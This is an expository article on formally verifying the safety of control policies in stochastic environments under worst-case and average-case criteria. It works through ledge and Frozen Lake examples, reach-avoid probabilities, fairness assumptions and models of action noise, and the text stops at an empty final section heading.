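# Worst-case and average-case safety verification of policies in stochastic environments

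## What does it mean to verify a policy whose actions can misfire?

Verifying the safety of a policy means trying to show, by proof or calculation, that following it will not lead to harm. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as turning left when an aircraft approaches from the right or raising a dose when blood pressure falls. The rule is often a neural network, trained on data or by trial and error rather than written by hand. Many policies operate in stochastic environments, where chance affects what follows an action. For example, a wheel may slip on a wet floor, a motor may fail, or a radio link may drop a command. Action noise is the random deviation between the action a policy chooses and what happens when a machine carries it out.

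When a policy's actions can misfire, its safety can be judged by a worst-case or an average-case criterion. A worst-case criterion must hold for every outcome the model allows, however improbable. An average-case criterion sets a requirement on a probability or an expected value, so rare outcomes count for less than common ones. A policy can meet one criterion and fail the other, as the example of a ledge five steps long shows.

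### A robot on a ledge

A robot has to cross a narrow ledge from one end to the other. At each position it can step forward or stay where it is. A step succeeds with probability 1 − q, and otherwise the robot falls off. Once the robot has fallen to the bottom or reached the far end, it stays there.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next states. The definition in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) also includes an initial state and labels, such as "goal" or "collision", that mark what holds in each state. The ledge has seven states: positions 0 to 5, where 5 is the goal, and "fallen", which is unsafe. The transition probabilities account for misfires. With q = 0.01, the action "step" at position 2 leads to position 3 with probability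 0.99 and to "fallen" with probability 0.01. The model assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if wet feet made slips more likely, the state would have to include wetness.

A policy fixes the action in every state. "Always step" is one policy and "always stay" is another. Once the actions are fixed, only chance determines what happens next, and the resulting model is called the induced Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies a verification tool of that name to bridge maintenance, describes this chain as a full account of the policy's observable behaviour: the states it visits, the transitions it takes and the probability of each outcome. A lookup table and a neural network that choose the same actions induce the same chain. To build the chain, the tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the possible next states,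 and repeats this for every reachable state.

Under the policy "always step", the robot arrives only if all five steps succeed. Slips are independent, so the probability of arriving is (1 − q)^5, which is 0.951 for q = 0.01 and 0.590 for q = 0.1.

This number is a reach-avoid probability, the probability of reaching a goal state without first entering an unsafe state. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) defines it using two random times. Let τ_R be the first time the process enters the set R of goal states, and τ_O the first time it enters the set O of unsafe states. Each time is infinite if the process never enters the corresponding set. The reach-avoid probability is then P(τ_R < τ_O).

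The words "without first" in that definition exclude runs in which the robot falls and later reaches the far end. If the drop were harmless to the robot and a ladder led back to the start, the robot would try again after every fall, and for any q below 1 it would eventually reach the far end with probability 1. Its reach-avoid probability would still be 0.951 or 0.590.

A probability of harm also means little without a stated horizon, the number of steps it covers. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the probability of reaching a set of states within k steps, and the probability of avoiding them as one minus that. With q = 0.1, the robot's probability of falling is 0.271 within three steps and 0.410 within five. Nothing more can happen on this ledge after five steps, so the five-step probability equals the unbounded one. On an endless ledge, the unbounded probability of falling would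 be 1 for every q above 0.

The worst-case calculation uses the same states but ignores the probabilities, keeping only the set of states that may follow each action. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) counts a policy as safe from a given state if none of its possible paths from there contains a fail state. It gives each fail state the value 1, and every other state the largest value among its possible successors under the policy. The policy is safe from exactly those states whose value is 0. On the ledge, "fallen" has the value 1 and the far end has the value 0. A step from position 4 may lead to either, so position 4 gets the larger value, 1. Position 3 then also gets 1, as does every earlier position back to the start.

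Since q appears nowhere in this calculation, the verdict on the walking policy is "unsafe" at q = 0.1, at q = 0.01 and at one in a billion. It changes only at q = 0, when the fall is no longer a possible outcome. (Here the worst case ranges over slips alone; it could also range over starting positions or sensor errors.)

### Standing still

On the ledge, the policy "always stay" passes the worst-case check for every q. Schmalz and Jain call a state safe if at least one safe policy exists from it, and they call a choice a fault if it can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. By these definitions, positions 0 to 4 are safe because the robot can stay. Every forward step is a fault, so repairing all the faults leaves a robot that never moves.

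| Policy | Can the robot fall? | Probability of falling | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always step, q = 0.01 | yes | 0.049 | 0.951 |
| Always step, q = 0.1 | yes | 0.410 | 0.590 |
| Always stay, any q | no | 0 | 0 |

Safety, which means never entering an unsafe state, is therefore a different property from reachability, which means eventually getting to the goal. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) calls a statement that something will not happen a safety property, and a statement that something must happen a liveness property. In one of its examples, two processes share a buffer. The producer must never put a message into a full buffer, and the consumer must never take one from an empty buffer. If neither process ever runs, both conditions hold, but no message arrives.

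Most real requirements combine safety and liveness. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls a 1985 result by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider: any correctness property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, and it holds exactly when both parts do. In a reach-avoid requirement, for example, the robot must not fall before it arrives (safety), and it must arrive (liveness). Each such property is true or false of a single run. The worst-case criterion requires the property to hold on all possible runs, while the average-case criterion limits the total probability of runs that violate it.

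A limit on the probability of harm, like a worst-case requirement, can keep a policy from ever attempting its goal. Omidi and colleagues construct an example with three states: a start, a goal and an unsafe state. One action stays put. The other, in one version of the example, leaves the process where it is with probability 0.9, reaches the goal with probability 0.09 and enters the unsafe state with probability 0.01. A policy that keeps trying the second action ends in the unsafe state with probability 0.1, and trying less often delays the outcome without changing that probability. If the permitted probability of harm is 0.09, no policy that applies the same rule at every visit may try at all, so the best such policy stays put and reaches the goal with probability 0. Omidi and colleagues avoid this by randomizing once at the start, so that the policy tries forever with probability 0.9 and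 otherwise stays forever. Harm then has probability 0.09 and success 0.81, so what a threshold allows depends on which kinds of policy are considered.

### Verification and testing

Testing runs the policy on chosen or random cases and looks for failures, while verification reasons about every case in the model. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) divides the literature along this line. A verification method either confirms that a specification always holds or produces a counterexample, such as a full run that ends in a collision. A testing method generates cases to probe the quality of the policy, and it needs a standard of correct behaviour to judge each one by.

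A failed test is conclusive, but we often learn much less from a passed test than it seems. Suppose the slip probability on the ledge is one in ten thousand and an engineer watches 1,000 complete walks. The chance of seeing no fall is about 61%, even though a fall is possible on every walk. Lamport explained the general problem in 1977, which is that there are too many possible sequences of events to try them all. If the induced Markov chain is small enough, a calculation on it avoids this problem by covering every path and its probability at once. Gross makes the same contrast between computing a probability on the whole chain and estimating it from sampled paths.

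A proof holds only for the model. If the real ledge is more slippery than the model's q implies, the figure of 0.951 does not apply to it, even though the arithmetic is correct.

### One decision or the whole loop

Much neural network verification concerns a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and illustrate it with a robot that has an obstacle directly ahead. The check establishes whether the network chooses "forward" for the sensor readings in that situation or for any readings within a small distance of them. It needs no model of how the robot moves. Multi-step, or closed-loop, verification considers the policy and its environment together, and checks that the robot stays outside the collision states at every later time from every permitted starting state.

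Step-wise tools are much more mature than closed-loop ones. Their best-known test problem is ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The version used for testing stores the advisories in 45 small neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the benchmark used in the yearly contest for such tools. It has ten properties, four that apply to all 45 networks and six that apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished. Closed-loop checking has no standard benchmarks yet, according to Marzari and colleagues, whose table of methods lists three multi-step entries and more than a dozen step-wise ones. Closed-loop checking is hard to scale because approximation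 errors accumulate with each step and the number of situations to cover grows quickly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes it as an open research question whether one scalable framework can serve both kinds of check.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed how much the difference matters by checking the closed loop for those networks. A typical single-decision property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It doesn't establish whether the turn comes early enough, or what the network will advise a second later. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collision states, generously assuming perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight, and advisories followed exactly and immediately. They usually found a collision within a minute of computation. In one case, the aircraft was already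 moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisories steered it back.

In random simulations run for comparison, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the altitude gap closed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained no collisions. None of this work included action noise, so the failures came from the sequence of decisions alone.

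Noise can also make a policy fail when every decision looks right. On the ledge, "step" is the only action that makes progress, and a check of single decisions would approve it at each of the five positions. With q = 0.1, the robot still falls in 41% of walks, because the modest risk at each step accumulates over the walk.

Small errors can also compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) discusses policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose such a policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε, rather than Tε, because the first mistake can take the policy into states that the expert never showed it, where it may keep erring for all the remaining steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes instead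 of 0.1. The paper's remedy is to let the learner act and to train it on the expert's choices in the states it reaches. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly linearly in T, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

Later results on robot control are less reassuring. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a copied policy can grow as 2^H over H steps, which is a factor of about a million for 20 steps. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measures how an action error spreads from individual states, both when the robot carries out a planned sequence of actions without checking new observations and when it replans along the way. Few states could be confidently identified as ones where the error died out. Where the measurement was conclusive, the error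 commonly grew, and ordinary training on demonstrations did not reliably teach the policies to recover.

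## What exactly do the two criteria require, and how far apart can they be?

Requiring a policy to work despite action noise can mean several things, and the choice between them can change which policy is best. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates this with an employee travelling to work. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The car takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which occurs one day in ten. The train gets the employee there within 37 minutes with probability 0.9 and within 40 minutes with probability 0.99, but it can be delayed repeatedly, so the journey has no maximum duration.

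Driving gives the employee the lowest average time. Only the train arrives within 40 minutes on at least 95% of days. If the journey must never take more than an hour, the employee has to cycle, because driving or waiting indefinitely for the train could take longer.

### A ladder of guarantees

Let φ be a property that is true or false of each run, such as "the robot reaches the goal without falling". Let P(φ) be the probability of φ in the Markov chain that the policy induces. A run is possible if each of its steps has probability above 0.

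| Guarantee | What the policy must achieve |
|---|---|
| Sure | every possible run satisfies φ |
| Almost sure | P(φ) = 1 |
| Threshold | P(φ) ≥ p, for a stated p below 1 |
| Nonzero | P(φ) > 0 |
| Expected cost | E(C) ≤ c, where C is the total cost of a run |

The sure guarantee is the worst-case criterion, and the others are average-case criteria. A threshold counts as an average-case criterion because the probability of harm is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 on runs with harm and 0 on the rest. A policy that gives a sure guarantee also gives an almost-sure one for the same property, and therefore meets every threshold. So a policy can fail the worst-case criterion and pass an average-case one for the same property, but not the reverse.

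*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2018) adds a limit-sure guarantee, which requires that for every number r below 1, some policy achieves P(φ) ≥ r. In finite models this usually makes no difference, because for a single condition of the kind the paper studies, which includes reaching a goal and avoiding a set of states, a limit-sure guarantee exists exactly when an almost-sure one does. Sure and almost-sure guarantees still differ.

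Expected cost is a separate criterion from those on the ladder. Randour and colleagues count a run that never arrives as infinitely long, so a finite expected journey time implies almost-sure arrival. In a finite Markov chain the converse also holds. Sure arrival is stronger because it also limits the journey time. If a controller can force arrival, it can do so within as many steps as there are states, because a run that returns to an earlier state could keep returning there for ever.

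Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) point out in *Expectations or Guarantees?* that a policy with a low expected cost may still do terribly in some unlikely situation, and that a policy chosen for its worst case may do poorly in the situations that usually occur.

Verification tools commonly accept threshold guarantees written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about probabilities over time. Gross gives two examples for a robot. The formula P≤0.01(◇ collision) means that the probability of the robot ever colliding is at most 0.01, where ◇ stands for "eventually". The formula P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) means that the probability of the robot reaching the goal without colliding first is at least 0.99. A robot that stays put, as in the ledge example, satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

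### Worst case over what, average over what?

"Worst case" and "average" mean little until we specify what varies. Slips are one of several sources of variation, and each source can be averaged over or treated as adversarial.

| What varies | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of actions | slips occur with stated probabilities | an adversary picks any possible slip |
| Start state | chance draws the start | every permitted start counts |
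| Transition probabilities | candidate models carry weights | every model in a set counts |
| Observations | sensor errors follow a distribution | any reading within a stated distance |
| Other agents | they move at random, or as observed | they move in whatever way is worst |

*The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) explains that in the analysis of MDPs, "worst case" typically refers to the worst way of making the choices that the model leaves open, while random outcomes are still averaged. A "worst-case expected running time" is therefore the average running time under the most unfavourable choices, and a single run can take longer. Gross uses P_min and P_max in the same sense, for the lowest and highest probability that any policy can give.

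Assumptions about other agents often introduce averaging that is easy to miss. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) models Pac-Man as an MDP by assuming that each ghost picks at random among the directions open to it, except that it never turns back. This makes the probability of winning well defined, but a policy that wins 95% of such games has no guarantee against ghosts that chase. If the ghosts are treated as opponents and other events remain random, the relevant measure is the value of the game, which Chatterjee and Piterman define as the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee against the opponent's most damaging reply. Different goals can also have requirements of different strengths. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2026) studies games in which the controller must reach some targets almost surely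 and others only with nonzero probability.

Averaging over surroundings can hide failures in the same way. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) examined agents that, on average, navigated randomly generated 3D mazes about as well as humans, and searched for the layouts on which the agents did worst. The agents failed to find the goal even in some simple mazes, and agents with different architectures often failed in the same mazes.

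When the possible environments form a short list, an exact calculation can replace the search. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, work with a finite set of candidate MDPs, such as layouts of a disaster area with different routes blocked. Even then, which plan is best in the worst case depends on what is measured. Suppose the best plan for a hard layout succeeds with probability 0.2, and the best plan for an easy layout with probability 0.9. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.2 in the hard layout and 0.5 in the easy one, and plan B with 0.15 and 0.85. Plan A has the better worst-case success probability. But Lutz and colleagues minimize the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best plan for the same layout. Plan B is better by that measure, because its largest shortfall is 0.05 and plan A's is 0.4.

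Practical guarantees often mix the two criteria. Randour and colleagues extend the commuting example to days on which there may be a rail strike, a road accident, both or neither, and the employee is not warned. They require a single policy that arrives on time with probability at least 0.95 in each of the four situations. The time limit is 40 minutes if there is no strike, 50 if there is only a strike, and 75 if there are both. One such policy is to walk to the station and wait at most twice, then run home for the car and leave the highway after failing twice to make progress. The probabilities are averages over delays, but the guarantee covers every situation, however rare. If the frequency of each situation were known, all four could instead be combined into one model with a single overall probability. That would be simpler, but if strikes were rare, a policy could do badly on every strike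 day and still meet the requirement.

### A small grid by hand

Frozen Lake is a standard test problem in which a robot crosses slippery ice with holes in it. The rules below come from *Frozen Lake* in Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments for learning by trial and error. The smaller map has four rows, SFFF, FHFH, FFFH and HFFG, where S is the start, F frozen ice, H a hole and G the goal. The robot moves in its chosen direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. A move off the edge leaves it where it is. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, so the average total reward is the probability of reaching the goal.

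Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from cell s, with no limit on the number of steps. V is 1 at the goal and 0 at every hole. Everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next cells s′. In words, the value of a cell is the average value of the cells that may come next, under the best action.

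The best policy is shown below, with positions written as (row, column), counting from 0. Each entry gives the action and the probability of success in seventeenths.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | left, 14 | up, 14 | up, 14 | up, 14 |
| Row 1 | left, 14 | hole | left, 9 | hole |
| Row 2 | up, 14 | down, 14 | left, 13 | hole |
| Row 3 | hole | right, 15 | down, 16 | goal |

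Many of these actions look counterproductive. At the start, the robot heads left into the edge and relies on a slip to carry it down. The direction the robot chooses determines which slips can happen, so heading away from a hole makes it impossible to slip into it.

To check the numbers, take the start. Heading left, the robot stays put with probability 2/3 and moves down with probability 1/3, so V(0,0) = (2V(0,0) + V(1,0))/3, which gives V(1,0) = V(0,0). Similar equations show that the whole top row, (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1) share one value, v. Five equations remain:

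- at (2,1): 2v = V(3,1) + V(2,2)
- at (3,1): 2V(3,1) = v + V(3,2)
- at (3,2): 2V(3,2) = V(3,1) + 1
- at (2,2): 3V(2,2) = v + V(1,2) + V(3,2)
- at (1,2): 3V(1,2) = v + V(2,2)

Their solution is v = 14/17, or about 0.824. No other action gives a higher average in any cell, so no policy can do better from the start. The robot falls with the remaining probability, 3/17. All of that risk comes from cell (1,2), which lies between two holes. The robot averages 9/17 visits to that cell per run and falls on a third of them.

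The Bellman equation alone does not determine an optimal policy or the true probabilities. Heading up at the start also gives an average of 14/17, because the robot then stays put or slips right into another cell whose value is 14/17. But a robot that heads up everywhere in the top row never leaves it and has no chance of arriving. Because the robot can stay in the top row forever, the equations also have a solution in which every top-row cell has the value 1. The true probabilities are the smallest solution, which the linear program that Randour and colleagues describe finds by minimizing the sum of the values.

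Among policies that reach the goal with the highest probability, some take far longer than others. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) studied a larger Frozen Lake grid where the intended move occurs with probability 0.8. The policy returned by Storm, a program that computes such probabilities, took 345 steps on average to reach the goal, while another policy with the same probability of success took 34. These averages must exclude runs that end in a hole, which would make the expected time infinite. Time limits also matter, because Gymnasium stops the 4×4 game after 100 steps and the best probability of reaching the goal by then is only about 0.74.

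The choice of start state also changes the result. Under the best policy, a robot that starts in a randomly chosen frozen cell (counting S as one) succeeds with probability 151/187, or about 0.807. From the worst start, (1,2), the probability is only 9/17, or about 0.529. Both figures average over slips. A stricter mixture of worst case and average case would require adequate odds at every cell the robot may reach. PCTL can express this because it allows one probability requirement inside another. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses this feature to state safety requirements. With a threshold of 0.8, the best policy passes at the start but fails at (2,2), where its chance of avoiding the holes is 13/17, or about 0.765.

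For the worst case, the question is from which cells the robot can surely avoid the holes. The answer comes from crossing out cells one at a time:

- (1,2) goes first, because every action there may end in a hole.
- At (2,2), only "left" rules out falling at once, but it may slip up to (1,2).
- At (2,1), only "down" rules out falling at once, but it may slip right to (2,2).
- At (2,0) and (3,1), the only action without an immediate risk may slip to (2,1).
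- At (1,0), the only such action may slip down to (2,0), and at (3,2) every action may lead to (2,2) or (3,1).

Only the top row and the goal remain. From the start, the only policy certain to avoid the holes is to head up forever, and it reaches the goal with probability 0. The worst-case criterion therefore rejects every policy that could reach the goal, including the one that does so 82% of the time.

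The two criteria rank positions differently. From (3,2), the cell beside the goal, the robot has a 94% chance of success, but no policy can guarantee safety. From the start, the chance is only 82%, yet the start counts as safe because the robot can stay there.

### A larger grid with a safe route

Gymnasium's 8×8 map has ten holes, but none are in the top row or the last column, so a policy can use only those cells. In the top row, the robot tries to move up, so it can only stay put or slip left or right. Once it reaches the top-right corner, it tries to move right, into the edge, so it can only stay put or slip up or down. The goal is at the bottom of that column, and the robot can never fall into a hole, however it slips.

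Let d_i be the average number of steps the robot needs to get from column i to column i + 1 for the first time. From column 0 it slips right with probability 1/3, so d_0 = 3. From a later column it may stay, move right, or move left and have to make up the lost ground:

d_i = 1 + d_i/3 + (d_{i−1} + d_i)/3, which gives d_i = d_{i−1} + 3.

The seven moves along the top row therefore take 3 + 6 + … + 21 = 84 steps on average. The seven moves down the last column take another 84, for a total of 168. The robot eventually arrives with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that it will. Within Gymnasium's limit of 200 steps for this map, it arrives in about 71% of runs.

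Now suppose an adversary chooses among the possible slips. It can keep the robot at the start forever by picking "up" at every step, since the edge then blocks the move. No policy can guarantee reaching the goal against such an adversary, because the start is a corner where each of the four actions has at least one possible outcome that leaves the robot in place.

The probability of reaching the goal is 1 when slips are random, and the value against an adversary is 0, so the gap is as large as it can be. Both calculations use the same policy and the same possible moves. Chatterjee and Piterman note that a game without chance always has the value 0 or 1 for each starting position.

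### Fairness

The adversary can stop the robot only by repeating the same kind of bad luck forever. With random slips, the probability that the robot is still at the start after 50 steps is (2/3)^50, or less than two in a billion, and it tends to 0 as the number of steps grows. A fairness assumption rules out such endless bad luck without assigning it a probability.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) distinguishes two versions of fairness. Under stochastic fairness, outcomes are random and each possible one has a positive probability, though the probabilities may be unknown. Under state-action fairness, if the robot takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often. This second definition does not refer to probability.

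State-action fairness is enough to get the robot across the 8×8 grid. Suppose the robot stayed in the top row forever without reaching the corner. It would then visit some cell infinitely often, always heading up. By fairness, it would slip right from there infinitely often, so it would also visit the next cell infinitely often. Repeating the argument shows that it reaches the corner, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, it then gets down the last column.

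Aminof and colleagues show that when the goal is only to reach some set of states, a finite-memory policy reaches it on all fair runs exactly when it reaches it with probability 1. Planning researchers call a policy that does this a strong cyclic solution, and one that reaches the goal on every run, fair or not, a strong solution.

The two versions of fairness can give different results for more complicated goals. Suppose a process moves between a left end, a middle and a right end. From either end it must return to the middle, and from the middle it may go to either end. The goal is to be at the left end and to be there again two steps later. If the process alternates strictly between the two ends, it takes each possible step infinitely often, so the run is fair by the state-action definition, but it never achieves the goal. If the moves are random, it achieves the goal with probability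 1, because it eventually goes left from the middle twice in a row. Aminof and colleagues found that the two notions had been confused in three published planning methods, which were stated for state-action fairness but whose reasoning is correct only for random outcomes.

Whether fairness is a reasonable assumption depends on the machine. Occasional wheel slip on ice may well satisfy it, but a jammed steering motor that permanently pulls left does not, and a robot relying on a slip to the right would then wait forever. An MDP can represent such a fault by including the motor's condition in the state, but a model in which every slip is an independent random event already has fairness built in. Fairness also puts no upper limit on how many steps a run can take, so calculating the figure of 168 requires the actual probabilities.

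No such assumption can rescue a policy that may enter an unsafe state. Ohlmann and colleagues characterize safety requirements as those whose violation shows after finitely many steps. If each action has finitely many outcomes, a run that reaches a hole does so through a finite series of moves, each with a probability above 0. Their product is also above 0. In such models, then, a policy that avoids holes with probability 1 avoids them surely, and the difference between sure and almost sure affects only whether the robot arrives. (With continuous noise this can fail, because a single exact value may be possible and still have probability 0.)

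### When do the exact probabilities matter?

As in the ledge example, a sure guarantee depends only on which outcomes are possible. The same is true of an almost-sure guarantee in a finite model. Aminof and colleagues recall the known result that changing the probabilities does not affect whether a given finite-memory policy meets an almost-sure guarantee, provided the set of possible outcomes stays the same.

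Nonzero guarantees work the same way. For finite games with both an opponent and chance, *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (2022) proves that the probability of reaching a target is above 0 exactly when the controller could force a visit to the target if it also chose the random outcomes. To reach the target surely, the controller must be able to force a visit even if the opponent chose them. Neither condition depends on the sizes of the probabilities.

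Expected costs, and verdicts for probability thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, depend on the sizes of the transition probabilities, and sometimes even small changes matter. For 4×4 Frozen Lake, Gross rounds the probability of the intended move to 0.33, and Storm then gives a best success probability of 0.822 instead of 0.824. This rounding alone would change the verdict if the required success probability were 0.823.

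On the 8×8 grid, a robot taking the route along the edge makes progress only by slipping sideways. If each sideways slip has probability r, the route takes 56/r steps on average. That is 168 steps for r = 1/3 and 560 for r = 0.1, the value that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use. The robot still arrives with probability 1 for every r above 0, but at r = 0 it never leaves the start.

The restriction to finite models is essential. Suppose a robot stands one step from its goal on an endless line, and each step takes it towards the goal with probability p and away from it otherwise. It arrives with probability 1 if p is at least 0.5 but only 2/3 if p = 0.4, even though the possible moves are the same in both cases. A queue that can grow without limit behaves similarly.

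An engineer who wants a worst-case guarantee therefore needs a complete list of what can go wrong, but not accurate slip rates. (For average-case guarantees, "What if the noise level itself is unknown?" covers uncertain rates.) A Frozen Lake variant in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) shows how much the list matters. It spreads the slip probability over one or more rings of cells instead of the two sideways neighbours. With two rings on the 8×8 map, a robot in the top row at (0,3) can slip into the hole two cells below it. The route along the edge is then no longer surely safe, even if the total probability of slipping is one in a billion.

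## How does action noise change the chance of reaching the goal or an unsafe state?

Action noise affects a policy's prospects through the transition probabilities. Let P₀(s′ | s, b) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the machine carries out action b. Let N(b | s, a) be the probability that it carries out b when the policy has chosen a. The noisy model then has the transition probabilities

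P(s′ | s, a) = Σ N(b | s, a) · P₀(s′ | s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. N describes how often the machine misfires and also what it does instead, which can matter more.

### Common noise models

On a grid, the mildest misfire is a command that has no effect, because a robot that stays put can't slide into a hole. If this is the only kind of misfire on the 4×4 Frozen Lake map, and each move succeeds with probability p > 0, a robot that follows the shortest safe route of six moves reaches the goal with probability 1. The noise only delays the robot, which takes 7.5 steps on average when p = 0.8 and 60 when p = 0.1.

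Sideways noise moves the robot perpendicular to its chosen direction. *ProbTest* (2025), which looks for errors in trained policies, uses the standard Frozen Lake rule, under which two thirds of moves go sideways. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains policies on a milder version, with probability 0.9 for the intended direction and 0.05 for each side. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot may move as intended, move sideways or stay where it is.

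A random action may also replace the chosen one. If this happens with probability ε and the replacement is drawn uniformly from four actions, the robot carries out its chosen action with probability 1 − 3ε/4 and each other action with probability ε/4. *MAVRL* (2026) raises the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.8 on grids with cliffs and traps, and notes that at high levels the robot takes unintended actions more often than the intended one. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) uses a Frozen Lake with this kind of noise, in which the intended move has probability 0.8 and the other three directions share the remaining 0.2 equally.

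The kind of noise changes the problem a lot, even on the same map. The table shows the highest possible probability of reaching the goal on the 4×4 map with no time limit, calculated from the Bellman equation as in the previous section.

| Noise | Best probability of arriving |
|---|---|
| Move succeeds with any probability above 0, otherwise no effect | 1 |
| 0.9 as intended, 0.05 to each side | 0.9997 |
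| 1/3 as intended, 1/3 to each side | 0.824 |
| 0.8 as intended, 1/15 in each other direction | 0.706 |

The robot in the last row slips on only a fifth of its moves but has worse odds than the one that slips on two thirds of them. When slips go only sideways, the robot can rule out a fall in most cells by heading away from the hole or into an edge. When slips can go in any direction, every step beside a hole carries a risk of at least 1/15, and the robot has to pass several holes. In the worst case, a robot that slips only sideways can still surely avoid the holes by staying in the top row, but no policy on this map is certain to avoid them when slips can go in any direction.

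### Small risks accumulate

Suppose a policy has probability q_t of entering an unsafe state at step t, given that it has not done so earlier. Its probability of surviving n steps is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_n).

The ledge formula is the special case in which every step has the same risk. If that risk is 1%, the probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and more than half of runs have failed by step 69.

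An engineer usually starts with a permitted total risk and works back to the permitted risk per step. If the total over 100 steps may be at most 0.1%, each step may carry a risk of 1 − 0.999^(1/100), or about 0.001%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so the same total over an hour permits a risk of about three in a hundred million per decision. The probability of harm during a run is never more than the sum of the probabilities of harm at the individual steps, even if the misfires depend on one another.

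On the standard 4×4 map, all of the best policy's risk comes from one cell, so a designer gains more by reducing visits to that cell than by making small improvements elsewhere.

The risk per step need not grow in proportion to the noise. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a simulated two-legged runner separately at several noise levels, adding normally distributed noise to every action. A recovery controller intervenes when the runner is in danger.

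| Standard deviation of the noise | Mean number of falls | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | 182 | 4,212 |
| 0.10 | 388 | 2,813 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 | 1,863 |

The number of falls varied so much among the ten training runs at each noise level that the difference between 164 and 182 means little. But doubling the noise from 0.10 to 0.20 more than quadrupled the average number of falls. At 0.20, the disturbances were about as large as the recovery controller's own corrections.

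### Independent slips and persistent faults

The survival formula allows the risk to differ from step to step, but using the same 1% at every step assumes that the risk at the next step doesn't depend on having survived so far. This assumption fails for many faults, such as a motor that is miswired at the start of a run and stays that way.

Compare two machines, each of which misfires with probability 1% at any given step of a 100-step run. The first slips independently at each step. The other has a fault in 1% of runs, and in those runs every step misfires. Both average one misfire per run, but their failure probabilities are far apart:

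| What ends the run | Independent slips | Persistent fault |
|---|---|---|
| One misfire | 63% | 1% |
| Three misfires in a row | about 0.01% | 1% |

Assuming that misfires are independent overestimates the risk if a single misfire is fatal, because the misfires are then spread over many runs. If the machine can recover from one or two misfires, the same assumption underestimates the risk by a factor of about 100. This underestimate matters for any safety argument that relies on retries or backup actions, since a second attempt with the same broken motor will fail like the first.

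Intermediate cases are common. Suppose a floor is dry on half of all days, with a 0.1% risk of a slip per step, and wet on the other half, with a 1.9% risk. Over 100 steps the robot survives on 90% of dry days and 15% of wet ones, or about 53% of days overall. A model with independent slips at the average rate of 1% predicts 37% survival, which is too low overall but more than twice the rate on wet days.

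When an MDP's state includes the machine's condition m, as suggested earlier for a jammed motor, m selects the transition probabilities:

P((s′, m) | (s, m), a) = P_m(s′ | s, a).

The initial condition m is random and then stays fixed. A policy can adapt only if it observes m or infers it from earlier misfires. If it observes only its current position, it will keep sending the jammed motor the same command.

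### Why noise changes which policy is best

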